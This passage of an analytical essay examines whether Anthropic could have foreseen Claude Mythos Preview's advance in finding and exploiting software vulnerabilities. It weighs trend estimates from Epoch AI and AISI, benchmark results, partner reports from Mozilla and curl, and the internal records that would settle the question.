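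The clearest admission of surprise in these posts is about the earlier model, Opus 4.6. Before looking for new bugs in Firefox, the red team had asked the model to reproduce old ones. Ben Asher and colleagues "were surprised" by how many it could, because each had taken people a lot of effort to find. They also worried that some of the answers had been in the training data. The claim is believable because it is small and comes with a reason. It also shows that the team had underestimated the previous model on a similar task, which should have made it expect more from the next one.

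### How far above the trend it was

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most direct estimate of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. It combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into a single score and fits a line to the scores of the best models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out soon afterwards, was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

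AISI measures the length of the security tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long each task takes a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends, but AISI can't say by exactly how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt.

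AISI calls its curve an imperfect model rather than a prediction, and it published the February figure only in May, after testing both models. Still, it has no obvious reason to misreport its earlier estimate. Judging by the figures, specialists outside Anthropic had already noticed faster progress by February, but extending their new trend would still have given too low an estimate.

Anthropic's own analysis covers general ability rather than hacking. It combined hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, into one score per model, then fitted two straight lines to its best models over time, with a bend between them. The result is a ratio:

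slope ratio = points gained per year after the bend / points gained per year before it

Anthropic put the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. When the bend is at the model immediately before Mythos Preview, the second line is fitted to only two models, so a modest error in one score would change the ratio a lot. Anthropic also says that the error bars for Mythos Preview are quite large, because the company had few benchmarks hard enough for the model. The score was probably above the trend, but citing the 4.3 without the 1.86 would be unwise.

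One would expect this bend if the hacking ability came from general improvements. But it doesn't show that Anthropic left hacking out of the training, because a company that also trained for hacking could have produced the same bend.

As with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a score above the trend doesn't show that the developer was surprised. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the score should be unsurprising because Mythos is larger than Opus, so it benefited from its size as well as from the usual progress over time. Anthropic knew the model's size. It also attributes the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers, who presumably had some idea that their work was useful. So Anthropic could have forecast a score above the trend.

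The exploits themselves would have been harder to forecast. Snell and colleagues' method, for example, requires fine-tuning weaker models on the task to see when the ability begins to appear. Anthropic had avoided training Sonnet 4.5 for advanced exploitation, which was sensible for a model it planned to sell, but it could have fine-tuned a private copy to make the forecast.

The model also improved between versions. Epoch AI found that an early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The first version AISI tested finished the network simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one finished it in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation that the first had failed. Someone at Anthropic who tested each version would therefore have anticipated some of the improvement, even if the earliest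 version surprised them.

### Whether the launch was an advertisement

Sceptics offered the simpler explanation that withholding a model advertises its power, and Anthropic filed to sell shares later that year. The same suspicion had come up in February, when Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had found over 500 serious vulnerabilities and people on a technology forum dismissed this as "just an ad". A former vulnerability researcher, quoted by Willison (2026), replied that finding vulnerabilities suited language models unusually well, because it relies on patterns, there is a huge public record to learn from, and feedback is quick. "Do not bet against LLMs on this", he wrote, two months before Mythos Preview launched. All of his reasons were public, so Anthropic had access to them too.

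Anthropic reported that expert reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity ratings for 89% of 198 vulnerabilities. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called this impressive but incomplete, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how many false alarms the model had produced before people filtered its output. Without that figure, readers couldn't tell whether the published examples were typical.

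The developers of curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, found little benefit from Mythos Preview. They had already used several AI tools on their code, and Mythos Preview found one additional vulnerability, which was minor, and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. A security start-up called AISLE also claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw is easier when someone has already pointed to the right code.

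Anthropic's partners reported much better results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs after scanning Firefox with Opus 4.6, and that Mythos Preview then found 271. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both more capable models and big improvements in its techniques for using them. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations in May were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use its models, and they might also have found many bugs by spending that much on Opus 4.6.

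The exploits are much harder to dismiss as hype. AISI has no financial stake in Anthropic, and ExploitBench, an academic benchmark, checked the transcripts of Anthropic's runs. On ExploitGym, another outside benchmark, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks within two hours, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. Anthropic also gave the model to Google and Microsoft, competitors that could have exposed a false claim.

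Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. The sceptics' best evidence suggests that older tools could already find most of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found. If so, Anthropic had good reason to expect that ability, which makes surprise less plausible. Surprise is more plausible for writing exploits, because Opus 4.6 had almost never succeeded in the Firefox tests.

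### The documents that would settle it

Four kinds of internal record would show whether the ability was untargeted and whether anyone expected it:

| Record | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| List of training tasks and what each rewarded | Whether the model practised finding or exploiting vulnerabilities | A general description of the data |
| Forecasts made before training | How likely staff thought the ability was | General statements that progress would be fast |
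| Schedule and scores of hacking tests during training | When staff first knew | The date of first internal use, 24 February, and the final results |
| Account of the research advances behind the model | Whether staff had reason to expect a jump | Anthropic's statement that people made them |

The task list matters most for Anthropic's claim that it "did not explicitly train" the model to hack. The list would need to include the reinforcement learning tasks, which a search of the original text would miss. The claim would be hard to defend if the list contained thousands of exercises in breaking into practice systems, and much stronger than it is now if the list contained only ordinary programming. If the list contained exercises in finding and fixing bugs, the kind of work Anthropic described in October 2025, the claim would be roughly half true.

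Anthropic may well have forecasts on file. Its safety policy required informal ones until February 2026, by which time much of the model's training had presumably taken place. But Anthropic says the policy didn't require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so the forecasts may have dealt with dangers other than hacking. The system card's chapter on hacking compares the model's scores with those of older models, not with any prediction.

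The test schedule would show whether the March statement was a forecast or a report. If the red team first ran its exploit tests on Mythos Preview after 6 March, the statement was a good prediction. If it ran them in the last days of February, the red team already knew that the gap was closing. External reviewers know more about the fourth record, because Anthropic gave them details about the research advances that it considers too sensitive to publish.

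Before training began, Anthropic could have published a cryptographic hash of its hacking forecasts, which would have put them on record while keeping them secret. It used the same method in its April post, which includes fifteen hashes of vulnerability reports and exploits that it couldn't yet publish safely.
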